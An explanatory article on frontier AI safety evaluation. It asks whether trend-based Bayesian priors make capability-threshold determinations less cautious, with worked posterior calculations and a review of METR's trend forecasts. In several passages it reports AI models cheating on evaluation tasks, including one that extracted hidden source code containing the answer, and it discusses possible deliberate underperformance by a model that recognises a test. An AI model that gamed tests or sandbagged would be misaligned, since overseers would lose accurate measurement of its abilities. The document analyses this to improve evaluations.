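# Do trend-based priors make dangerous-capability determinations less cautious?

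## Capability thresholds, noisy tests and trend forecasts

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it or use it internally. Many publish a safety framework that sets *capability thresholds* in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to add safeguards or restrict the model. A *determination* is the formal judgment of whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Tests are often inconclusive, and some evaluators then also consider the long-run trend in AI capabilities, which they can extend to predict how capable the new model should be. The worry is that a reassuring trend will lead them to discount an alarming test result.

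The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute or estimated risk. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can reach the same ability with less of it. Risk estimates would measure danger more directly, and aviation regulators do set limits on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But those regulators have decades of flight data, and frontier AI has no comparable record. Capability thresholds are a compromise between these two options and are the most common type.

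### Three current thresholds

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when the user supplies only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. About three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the company's determination that Astra met the threshold. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and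 it opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for the production of novel chemical or biological weapons. A threshold it added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The safeguards in this field are mostly filters and access rules. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available form, Fable, blocks most biology research tasks and passes the request to another model, while organisations have to apply for the less restricted form, Mythos.

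Part of the threshold for AI research automation concerns the pace of a whole company's progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's version. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Its planned responses include recording critical AI development activity, using AI to search those records for security threats, and systematically testing whether its models are pursuing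 aims of their own.

Evaluators cannot test for these capabilities directly, because they cannot let a model attack many real critical systems or wait to see whether someone builds a weapon with it. They use benchmark tasks, expert trials and questionnaires as proxies. This worked well enough while models were weak, because a model that failed an easy proxy was plainly below the threshold. A test or argument meant to show that a model is below a threshold is called a *rule-out*. Rule-outs have become harder to achieve. When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, it conceded that being confident of this was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

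### Why tests are noisy near a threshold

Incomplete elicitation lowers the estimate of a model's ability, and a benchmark that has become too easy usually does too. A shortage of hard tasks, cheating by the model, and surveys of staff can each raise or lower the estimate.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do, with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. Poor elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. The software used to run the model also affects scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the same tasks through two testing systems and found that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly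 higher on one of them. More recently, models' outputs have increasingly included remarks that they may be in a test. Help Net Security reports that such remarks were more common in the latest Fable and Mythos models than in any other recent Claude model. A model that underperformed on tests it recognised would look weaker than it is, although Anthropic raised the more general concern that behaviour outside tests becomes harder to predict.

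A benchmark is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities, which gives only a lower bound on its ability. Contamination can instead make a model look stronger than it is, if its training data included the answers. OpenAI was concerned about contamination in ExploitBench, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The replacement reduces that risk, but 20 items is a small sample.

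Having few hard tasks is a general problem. METR's main suite of software and research tasks has 228 entries, and only 31 of them would take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31; the rest are estimates. A model near the frontier passes most of the short tasks, so its score depends on a few dozen long ones. In a study of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that dropping the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 7. The study also suggests that errors in task length inflate the strongest models' scores, because tasks with overestimated lengths are overrepresented among those that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading scores by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

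Then there is cheating, where a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026), in its evaluation of the model, worked out what the scoring rule does to the result, which it gives as a length of task in human working time:

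| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underrates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

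Evaluators use staff surveys where benchmarks are no longer enough, especially for research automation, since people who use a model all day might be expected to know what it can replace. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, thought that the company's survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which biases the result towards "below the threshold". Other surveys may overstate capability. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided,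 while the benchmark scores of the company's models were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things, so an evaluator who knows only the productivity estimate still has to guess at the pace of progress.

### Two measures of the trend

METR's scores come in hours because they are *time horizons*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model each task several times, records passes and failures, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to them:

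p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task.

Failing very easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured horizon, because those failures flatten the curve and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The name also misleads people into thinking that a model with a 12-hour horizon works alone for 12 hours, when it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The figure doesn't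 carry over to other kinds of work either. METR notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

When METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. METR put the doubling time at about 196 days for all models since 2019, and at 89 days for models since 2024. A forecast depends heavily on which period is used. A 12-hour horizon would grow in six months to about 23 hours at the slower rate and about 50 hours at the faster one.

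The other main measure is a *capabilities index*, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Estimating the abilities and difficulties together puts models on a common scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, much as an examiner can compare pupils who took different papers with some questions in common.

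An index of this kind depends less on any single flawed test than a time horizon does, but its points have no natural meaning. Although a ten-point gain is progress, somebody still has to argue what score amounts to the ability to attack a hardened network.

### From forecast to determination

An evaluator forecasts a new model's capability by extending the trend line to the model's release date and allowing for how far earlier models were from the line. This gives a probability for each possible capability level. These probabilities are a *prior*, which is what the evaluator believes before counting the new test results, and a prior based on the trend of earlier models is a *trend-based prior*. The evaluator could instead use a *flat prior*, which gives every level on the chosen scale the same probability, so that the test result alone sets the estimate. Another option is a *pessimistic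 prior*, which is centred at or above the threshold, so that the evaluator needs evidence to conclude that the model is below it.

Combining the prior with the test result gives the *posterior probability* that the model has crossed the threshold. The more precise input gets more weight. A noisy test therefore changes a confident prior only slightly, which is sensible if the confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

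A *false alarm* is a determination that a threshold has been crossed when it has not, and a *miss* is a determination that it has not been crossed when it has. *Cautious* evaluators lean towards declaring a threshold crossed, accepting more false alarms in order to have fewer misses. The posterior probability at which they should declare it crossed depends on how much harm each error would do.

Suppose a developer treats a 50% time horizon of 40 hours as the sign that a model has crossed a threshold. The trend predicts 20 hours for the new model, and earlier models have rarely strayed from the trend by more than a factor of two. A week before launch, the test gives an estimate of 60 hours, with an interval from 15 to 240, and the evaluators disagree about how to score some suspicious runs. Based on the test alone, the model is more likely than not to have crossed the threshold. Combining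 the test with the trend lowers the best estimate to below 40 hours, and the evaluators have to decide whether that is a good enough reason to declare the threshold not crossed.

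## How a trend prior changes the probability that a threshold is crossed

The evaluators in that launch-week dispute need the posterior probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and a rule for how high that probability may go before they declare the threshold crossed.

### Combining the trend with the test

Put capability on a scale where 0 is the threshold and positive values lie above it. The model's true position is θ, which nobody observes. The trend predicts m, with a standard deviation s that reflects how far earlier models strayed from the line. The test reads x, with a standard error σ. If both kinds of error follow a normal bell curve, Bayes' rule tells the evaluator to multiply the two curves:

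posterior density of θ ∝ exp(−(θ − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − θ)² / 2σ²)

Let a = 1/s² and b = 1/σ². These are the *precisions* of the trend and the test, and they are large when the scatter is small. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the combined exponent is −½ times this sum:

a(θ − m)² + b(θ − x)² = (a + b)θ² − 2(am + bx)θ + terms without θ

Completing the square turns the right-hand side into (a + b)(θ − M)² plus a constant, where

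M = (am + bx) / (a + b)

The constant only rescales the curve, so the posterior is another normal curve, centred on M with variance 1/(a + b). Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through the same steps with numbers in *Conjugate priors*, a set of MIT course notes. A prior centred on 4 with variance 8, combined with a measurement of 3 with variance 5, gives a posterior centred on 3.38 with variance 3.08.

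M is an average of the trend's prediction and the test result, weighted by precision. In the launch-week case, the trend predicts 20 hours and the test gives 60. The trend's error is half the test's on a logarithmic scale, so its precision is four times as great and it gets four fifths of the weight. The combined estimate is about 25 hours.

The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is the area under the posterior curve to the right of 0. This equals Φ(M√(a + b)), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z.

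The posterior variance, 1/(a + b), does not depend on m or x, so the evaluator ends up equally confident whether the trend and the test agree or contradict each other. Another of Orloff and Bloom's examples has a prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 1 and a measurement of 6.5 with a standard error of two thirds. That measurement is more than five standard deviations from what the prior predicted. A sensible person would suspect a problem with the prior or the instrument, yet the formula returns an estimate of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.55, narrower than either input. Mixture priors, which allow for an occasional trend break, handle such conflicts better.

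### The action cutoff

Let P be the posterior probability that the model has crossed, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Correct determinations cost nothing extra. Declaring the threshold crossed then costs (1 − P) × C_false on average, and declaring it not crossed costs P × C_miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. Declaring the threshold crossed is cheaper when

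P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the action cutoff. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/11, or 9.1%, and at 20 times it is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Medical decision theory has a similar rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with C_miss and H with C_false gives the formula above. Djulbegovic and colleagues say clinicians have not widely used the rule because its cutoffs seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting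 examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lump is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

The rule needs a calibrated probability. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for checking predicted probabilities, points out that badly calibrated probabilities often lead to poor decisions under cutoffs of this kind. If models that evaluators rate at 7% turn out to have crossed the threshold 20% of the time, comparing 7% with the 9.1% cutoff gives the wrong answer. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability and the consequences have to be independent, or the same outcomes will count twice. An evaluator who raises the probability because a miss would be terrible, and then applies a low cutoff for the same reason, makes a similar mistake, though some people would rather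 put the caution in the prior than in the weights given to errors.

No test can determine how much worse a false negative is than a false positive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in discussing which thresholds should trigger outside audits, notes that stakeholders may differ in their tolerance for each error. Evaluators who weigh the errors differently can reach opposite determinations even when they agree on every probability.

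### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each unit on the scale is a doubling of the 50% time horizon, and the threshold is 0, which represents 40 hours. The trend predicts −2, or 10 hours, with a standard deviation of 1. The test result is +0.5, or about 57 hours, with a standard error of 1.5.

That test is noisy, but plausibly so. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the usual confidence intervals at about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly half a doubling. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheating runs discarded was far wider and would correspond to a standard error of about 2.5 doublings.

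The trend's precision is 1 and the test's is 1/2.25, or 0.444. The posterior mean is (−2 + 0.444 × 0.5)/1.444 = −1.23, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√1.444 = 0.83. The threshold is therefore 1.48 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that the model has crossed it is 7%.

With a flat prior, the probability that the threshold is crossed depends only on the test result, and is Φ(0.5/1.5), or 63%. A pessimistic prior centred on 0, also with a standard deviation of 1, gives a posterior mean of +0.15 and a probability of 57%.

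| Prior | Best estimate | Probability crossed | Miss costs 10 times as much (cutoff 9.1%) | Miss costs 20 times as much (cutoff 4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend (−2, SD 1) | −1.23 | 7% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Flat | +0.50 | 63% | Crossed | Crossed |
| Pessimistic (0, SD 1) | +0.15 | 57% | Crossed | Crossed |

The choice of prior changes the decision if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 20 times as bad. With the trend prior, the decision changes when a miss is a little over 13 times as bad. Anyone who thinks an undetected cyber or biological capability would be hundreds of times worse than an unnecessary delay should therefore declare this model over the threshold, even with the trend counted in full. The trend affects the decision only when a miss is moderately worse than a false alarm or the posterior probability is very low.

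Restating this in odds shows how strong the test evidence must be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the cost rule to the release of AI models. Let L be the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm, and let O be the prior odds that the model is dangerous. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the test result is if the model is dangerous as it is if the model is acceptable. The developer should release the model only if the resulting odds are at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O).

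The pessimistic prior starts at even odds that the threshold has been crossed. At 10 to 1, evaluators who use it need a result that cuts those odds by a factor of ten before they can declare the threshold not crossed. The trend prior starts at a 2.3% chance of crossing, already below the 9.1% cutoff, so the model would pass without being tested. To reverse that, a test result has to multiply the odds of crossing by 4.3, and a reading of +0.5 multiplies them by only 3.2. At 20 to 1, the required factor is 2.1, so the same reading would reverse the pass.

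Kaur's figures for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs, show how hard it can be to cut the odds that a model is dangerous tenfold. Suppose a dangerous model would produce a harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.5%. Evaluators then need 458 independent prompts with no harmful output to achieve that cut. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, they need 46,049. Public benchmarks of the kind Kaur audited have at most 2,100. For rare behaviours, a test with no harmful outputs is therefore such weak evidence that the prior largely determines the result. A team with a pessimistic prior could find no practical way to clear a model that a team with a trend prior would have cleared at the start.

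### Error rates over many models

A single case can't show which prior is better, because nobody knows the model's true capability. Evaluators can better compare the priors by asking how often each would lead to mistakes across many models, given the same test and 10-to-1 cutoff.

Under each prior, the 9.1% probability cutoff corresponds to a minimum test reading. The posterior probability that the threshold is crossed is 9.1% when the posterior mean is 1.34 posterior standard deviations below the threshold. For the trend prior, that mean is −1.11, and solving (−2 + 0.444x)/1.444 = −1.11 gives a reading of x = +0.89. Evaluators who use the trend prior will therefore declare the threshold crossed only when the reading is at least +0.89. The minimum reading is −2.00 for the flat prior and −3.61 for the pessimistic one.

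We can compare models that are exactly where the trend predicts, at −2, with models that have broken from the trend and just crossed the threshold, at +0.5.

| Prior | Lowest reading that leads to "crossed" | False alarms, model truly at −2 | Misses, model truly at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | +0.89 | 3% | 60% |
| Flat | −2.00 | 50% | 5% |
| Pessimistic | −3.61 | 86% | 0.3% |

With this test, the trend prior clears three in five models that have just crossed the threshold. The flat prior catches nearly all of them, but it also stops half of the models that are two doublings short of the threshold. The pessimistic prior stops almost every model, so the test is of little use because its result can hardly change the answer.

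Which of these is cheapest depends on how common trend breaks are. *Out of a hundred trials* (2021), a paper on software that verifies speakers by their voices, gives the standard formula for the average cost:

average cost = C_miss × (share of models that have crossed) × (miss rate) + C_false × (share that have not) × (false-alarm rate)

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, and 5 models in 100 are breaks, the trend prior's weighted errors total about 33 (2.6 from false alarms and 30 from misses). The flat prior's total is about 50, almost all of it from false alarms. With 10 breaks in 100, the trend prior's total rises to about 63, while the flat prior's is still about 50. The two totals are equal when just under 8% of models are breaks. The pessimistic prior has a lower total than the trend prior when breaks exceed about 12% of models, but a lower total than the flat prior only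 when they exceed about 45%.

The frequency of above-threshold models at which a trend prior stops being useful is lower than the forecast's confidence might suggest. A trend prior centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1 implies that about one in 44 models (2.3%) will be above the threshold. If the real figure is one in 12, evaluators would do better to ignore the trend, even though most models would still be below the threshold. Telling those two frequencies apart takes a long record of past forecasts, which may not exist for real trends.

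If a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, both priors lead to "crossed" at lower readings, and the break-even frequency moves only to about 7%. The size of the breaks matters more. If the models that break the trend land at +2 instead of +0.5, they are easier to detect, the trend prior misses 23% of them, and the break-even frequency rises to about 17%. This assumes that missing a much stronger model is no worse than missing one that has barely crossed, which probably favors the trend prior too much. The comparison also allows only one test per model. A second independent test would reduce the noise, and so reduce the influence of every prior.

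### When the trend is the more cautious input

So far the trend has been reassuring and the test alarming. In the opposite case, the trend predicts +1 and the test reads −1, with the same standard deviation and standard error. The posterior mean is then (1 − 0.444)/1.444 = +0.38, and the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 68%. A flat prior gives 25%, so in this case evaluators who ignore the trend are less cautious than those who use it.

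Both figures are above the 9.1% cutoff, so both lead to "crossed" at 10 to 1. If the test result is −2.5 instead, the flat prior gives 5% and leads to "not crossed", while the trend prior gives 46% and still leads to "crossed". Evaluators may get a low score like this if the model has held back on a test it recognised, or if they have elicited its abilities badly. A forecast that the model should be over the threshold gives them a reason to distrust the score.

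The exact condition for the trend prior to be more cautious than the flat prior is m > kx, where

k = (√(1 + r) − 1) / r and r = σ²/s²

The factor k is always between 0 and ½, and is 0.36 with the example's values. When the test reads close to the threshold, kx is close to 0, so a trend above the threshold makes the determination more cautious and a trend below it makes it less cautious. For readings further away, the cutoff, kx, moves away from the threshold. At a reading of +0.5, a prior makes the determination more cautious only if it is centred above +0.18. This is why the "pessimistic" prior, centred on 0, gave a slightly lower probability than the flat one (57% against 63%). That prior is far more cautious when the test reads low, which is where most of its extra false alarms come from.

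How strongly the trend pulls depends on its spread relative to the test's error. Returning to the first case, with the trend at −2 and the test at +0.5, only the prior's standard deviation changes in this table:

| Standard deviation of the trend prior | Weight on the trend | Probability crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 69% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% |
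| Flat | 0% | 63% |

The same trend and test result can give almost any probability between "practically impossible" and "more likely than not". Even increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 raises the probability from 7% to 10%, which is enough to reverse the determination at 10 to 1. A more precise test also raises the probability. With a standard error of 0.5, about what METR's usual intervals suggest, the trend prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give 50%.

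An evaluator who defends a trend prior therefore has to justify its width. The scatter of earlier models around a fitted line is easy to measure, but it leaves out the uncertainty about which trend to fit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to METR's results and finds that they match the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Under the ordinary straight-line trend, the doubling time is about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Over a six-month forecast, that interval is only about a fifth of a doubling either way, so an evaluator who looked only at this trend would think the forecast was very secure.

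The choice of period can shift the forecast by more than that. Forecasts based on METR's two doubling times, for models since 2019 and since 2024, differ by about 1.1 doublings after six months. Raising the centre of the example's prior by that amount, from −2 to −0.9, increases the probability of crossing the threshold from 7% to 29%.

### What a flat prior assumes

A flat prior also contains assumptions, the largest of which is the choice of scale. It might seem more neutral than a trend prior, whose width and centre matter so much, because it appears to base the conclusion on the test result alone.

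The flat prior in the example gives equal probability to each doubling, so 20 to 40 hours is as likely as 40 to 80. An evaluator could just as well give equal probability to each hour, which would make 40 to 80 hours twice as likely as 20 to 40. If the possible horizons run from 0 to 400 hours, this second prior gives a 90% chance that the model's horizon is above 40 hours.

*Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of statistical methods in cosmology, explains that a prior that is flat on one scale can be strongly informative on another, because converting it multiplies it by the rate at which the first scale changes with the second. In the example, a prior that is flat in hours becomes proportional to 2^θ when θ counts doublings. Multiplying this by the test's bell curve and completing the square moves the centre from x to x + σ² ln 2. With σ = 1.5, the shift is 1.56 doublings.

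With a prior that is flat in hours, a reading of +0.5 gives a 92% probability of crossing, compared with 63% for the prior that is flat in doublings. In the reversed case, where the test reads −1, the probability is 65% instead of 25%, nearly as high as with the alarming trend. At the 10-to-1 cutoff, a team using the flat-in-hours prior would declare the threshold crossed for any reading above −3.56. Both this value and the resulting false-alarm rate, 85%, are almost the same as for the openly pessimistic prior. Two teams could both describe their prior as flat and use the same test on the same models, but the team whose prior is flat in doublings would stop 50% of the harmless models and the team whose prior is flat in hours would stop 85%.

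Benchmark pass rates have the same problem. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) shows that a uniform prior on a success rate between 0 and 1 is no longer uniform after conversion to the logistic scale, the kind of scale capabilities indices use. An evaluator who treats all pass rates as equally likely therefore favors some index scores over others.

Statisticians have ways of choosing a scale. *Bayes in the sky* recommends a prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale when a quantity's order of magnitude is unknown. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) describes the Jeffreys prior, a rule that gives consistent answers whichever scale one starts from. In the worked example, where the test's error is the same size everywhere on the logarithmic scale, the Jeffreys prior is flat in doublings. That is a fair reason to prefer 63% to 92%. But the Jeffreys rule is based on how the test behaves and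 doesn't account for which capability levels are plausible for a model released this year.

Leaving that information out can make the resulting probabilities too extreme. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman (2020) consider an estimate that is one standard error above zero, which most researchers would treat as little better than noise. A flat prior turns it into an 84% probability that the true value is positive, or odds of about 5 to 1. At two standard errors, the probability is 39 in 40. They argue that anyone who regularly bet at those odds would lose money, because true effects in most fields of research are smaller than a flat prior implies. Their argument relies on experience of earlier studies, and experience of earlier models can serve the same purpose here, so their criticism is partly a case for using the trend.

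The overconfidence also does not reliably favor caution, because a flat prior does not correct for a test that underrates the model. If the test reads −3, two standard errors below the threshold, the flat prior gives a 2% chance that the model has crossed, and the evaluators would declare it not crossed even at a cost ratio of 20 to 1. The pessimistic prior gives 13%, which is high enough for them to declare it crossed at either cost ratio.

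Ecologists have had the same argument. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015) examines the survival of kit foxes and declines in amphibian populations. It objects to non-informative analysis because the same data and model can support different conclusions depending on how the analyst writes down the parameters. It suggests that an openly subjective prior, based on expert opinion, may be preferable because others can see the judgment in it. A published trend forecast has that advantage over an unexplained flat prior, because anyone can see and dispute its centre and width.

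Even the logarithm of hours may be the wrong measure of capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A prior that is flat in log-hours gives the two steps equal probability, while one that is flat in difficulty gives more to the second.

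The irregularity they found is at task lengths too short to matter much directly for a 40-hour threshold. But METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so nobody has measured whether the relationship stays straight at 40 hours, where the evaluators in the example would set the threshold.

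## Trend evidence in actual determinations

Published determinations by both METR and Anthropic have relied on trends, though without working through a prior and a posterior as above. METR extended the trend in OpenAI's models to estimate the most they might be able to do six months later. In another evaluation, it relied partly on the long-run trend to judge a model whose test results it could not trust. Anthropic monitored the slope of the trend in its own models for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

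### An upper limit on OpenAI's next models

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of humans. Either could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so METR wanted to know what this model could do and what models OpenAI might have six months later.

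The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR called the new result on trend, but this was not a hard standard to meet, since the result fell inside the 95% intervals of two trends, one doubling every seven months and the other every four.

METR then projected the trend forward. It used a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, drawing groups of related results as well as single ones. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR extended a line from each resample and took the 97.5th percentile of the lines at every future date, which gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

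Before extending the trend lines, METR moved the model's date 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have been using something equally capable internally before the release. This shift raises every later point on the line, adding about 40% to the forecast if horizons double every four months and about 20% if they double every seven. METR chose the 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Confidential information from OpenAI later persuaded METR that a rounder limit of 20 hours was justified, but outsiders cannot check that information.

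METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon, the limit of the forecast, would still fall short of both dangers. It did not specify the horizon at which either would begin. A 20-hour model would fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. If people need a tenth of the original time to review and correct the code, the work can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly the AI writes it. METR also expected real performance to lag behind benchmark scores. Earlier agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

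The 97.5th percentile is less cautious than it sounds because it covers only the uncertainty within the trend. METR stated that its projection assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, that it could not rule these out, and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. The chance of exceeding 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore higher than 2.5%. With a 10% chance of a trend break large enough to exceed that limit, the total would have been about 12%.

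The trend hardly affected the determination for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. METR found 14 runs in which the model had cheated and scored them as failures. It also identified seven tasks that seemed faulty. Counting the cheating runs as successes and removing the faulty tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper end of 17.4 hours. Even that upper end was below 20 hours, so the test alone supported "not crossed" under any reasonable scoring rule.

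METR's use of the trend as evidence against deliberate underperformance is easier to fault. METR could not rule out that the model had recognised the test and held back. It found no sign of this in 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning, but it put more weight on a modest improvement matching OpenAI's expectations, other benchmark scores and its own impressions of the model. Those comparisons are useful checks against a model that does badly on one test and well elsewhere, but much weaker against one that holds back consistently, because a large hidden gain would then look like an ordinary on-trend result. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had suppressed the relevant abilities, which it did not verify.

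METR corrected another problem with its use of trends. Its earlier forecast for GPT-5 had covered only "incremental development", defined as gains no larger than that from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This definition nearly guaranteed a forecast of low risk because it excluded any alarming jump. METR acknowledged the circularity and said it would define future forecasts by inputs such as time or computing power. A six-month forecast, for example, would be wrong if an alarming jump occurred within those six months.

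### What happened by April 2026

The limit held for the OpenAI models that METR measured soon afterwards. METR put GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) at about six and a half hours each, roughly half the projected worst case. That is mildly reassuring, but a limit set at the 97.5th percentile should hold almost every time, so one success doesn't show whether the limit is good or far too loose.

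Other developers' models did better. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's 12-hour horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more. These results did not refute METR's projection, because it estimated growth from OpenAI's models alone, but they show that a limit for one company can be a poor guide to what the leading developer will have on the same date.

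A change in the test also complicates the comparison. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite by about a third and more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more. On the new suite, the unchanged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 3 hours 57 minutes, 46% more than before. Raising the old projection by the same percentage gives about 19 hours 40 minutes. By that rough conversion, Opus 4.6 was well under the limit, but it is unknown whether Mythos Preview exceeded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five tasks in the new suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

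The old suite would also have had trouble detecting a breach. METR had combined the best result any model achieved on each task into an imaginary "composite" model, which had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The 13-hour projection was therefore near the top of what the suite could measure. If OpenAI had produced a model with a 30-hour horizon, METR would have seen that it was very strong but would have struggled to tell how far it exceeded the forecast.

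### When the GPT-5.6 Sol tests failed

The scoring of cheating runs mattered far more when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those runs as successes had changed the estimate for Codex-Max by about an hour, but it raised the estimate for Sol more than twentyfold, as described earlier.

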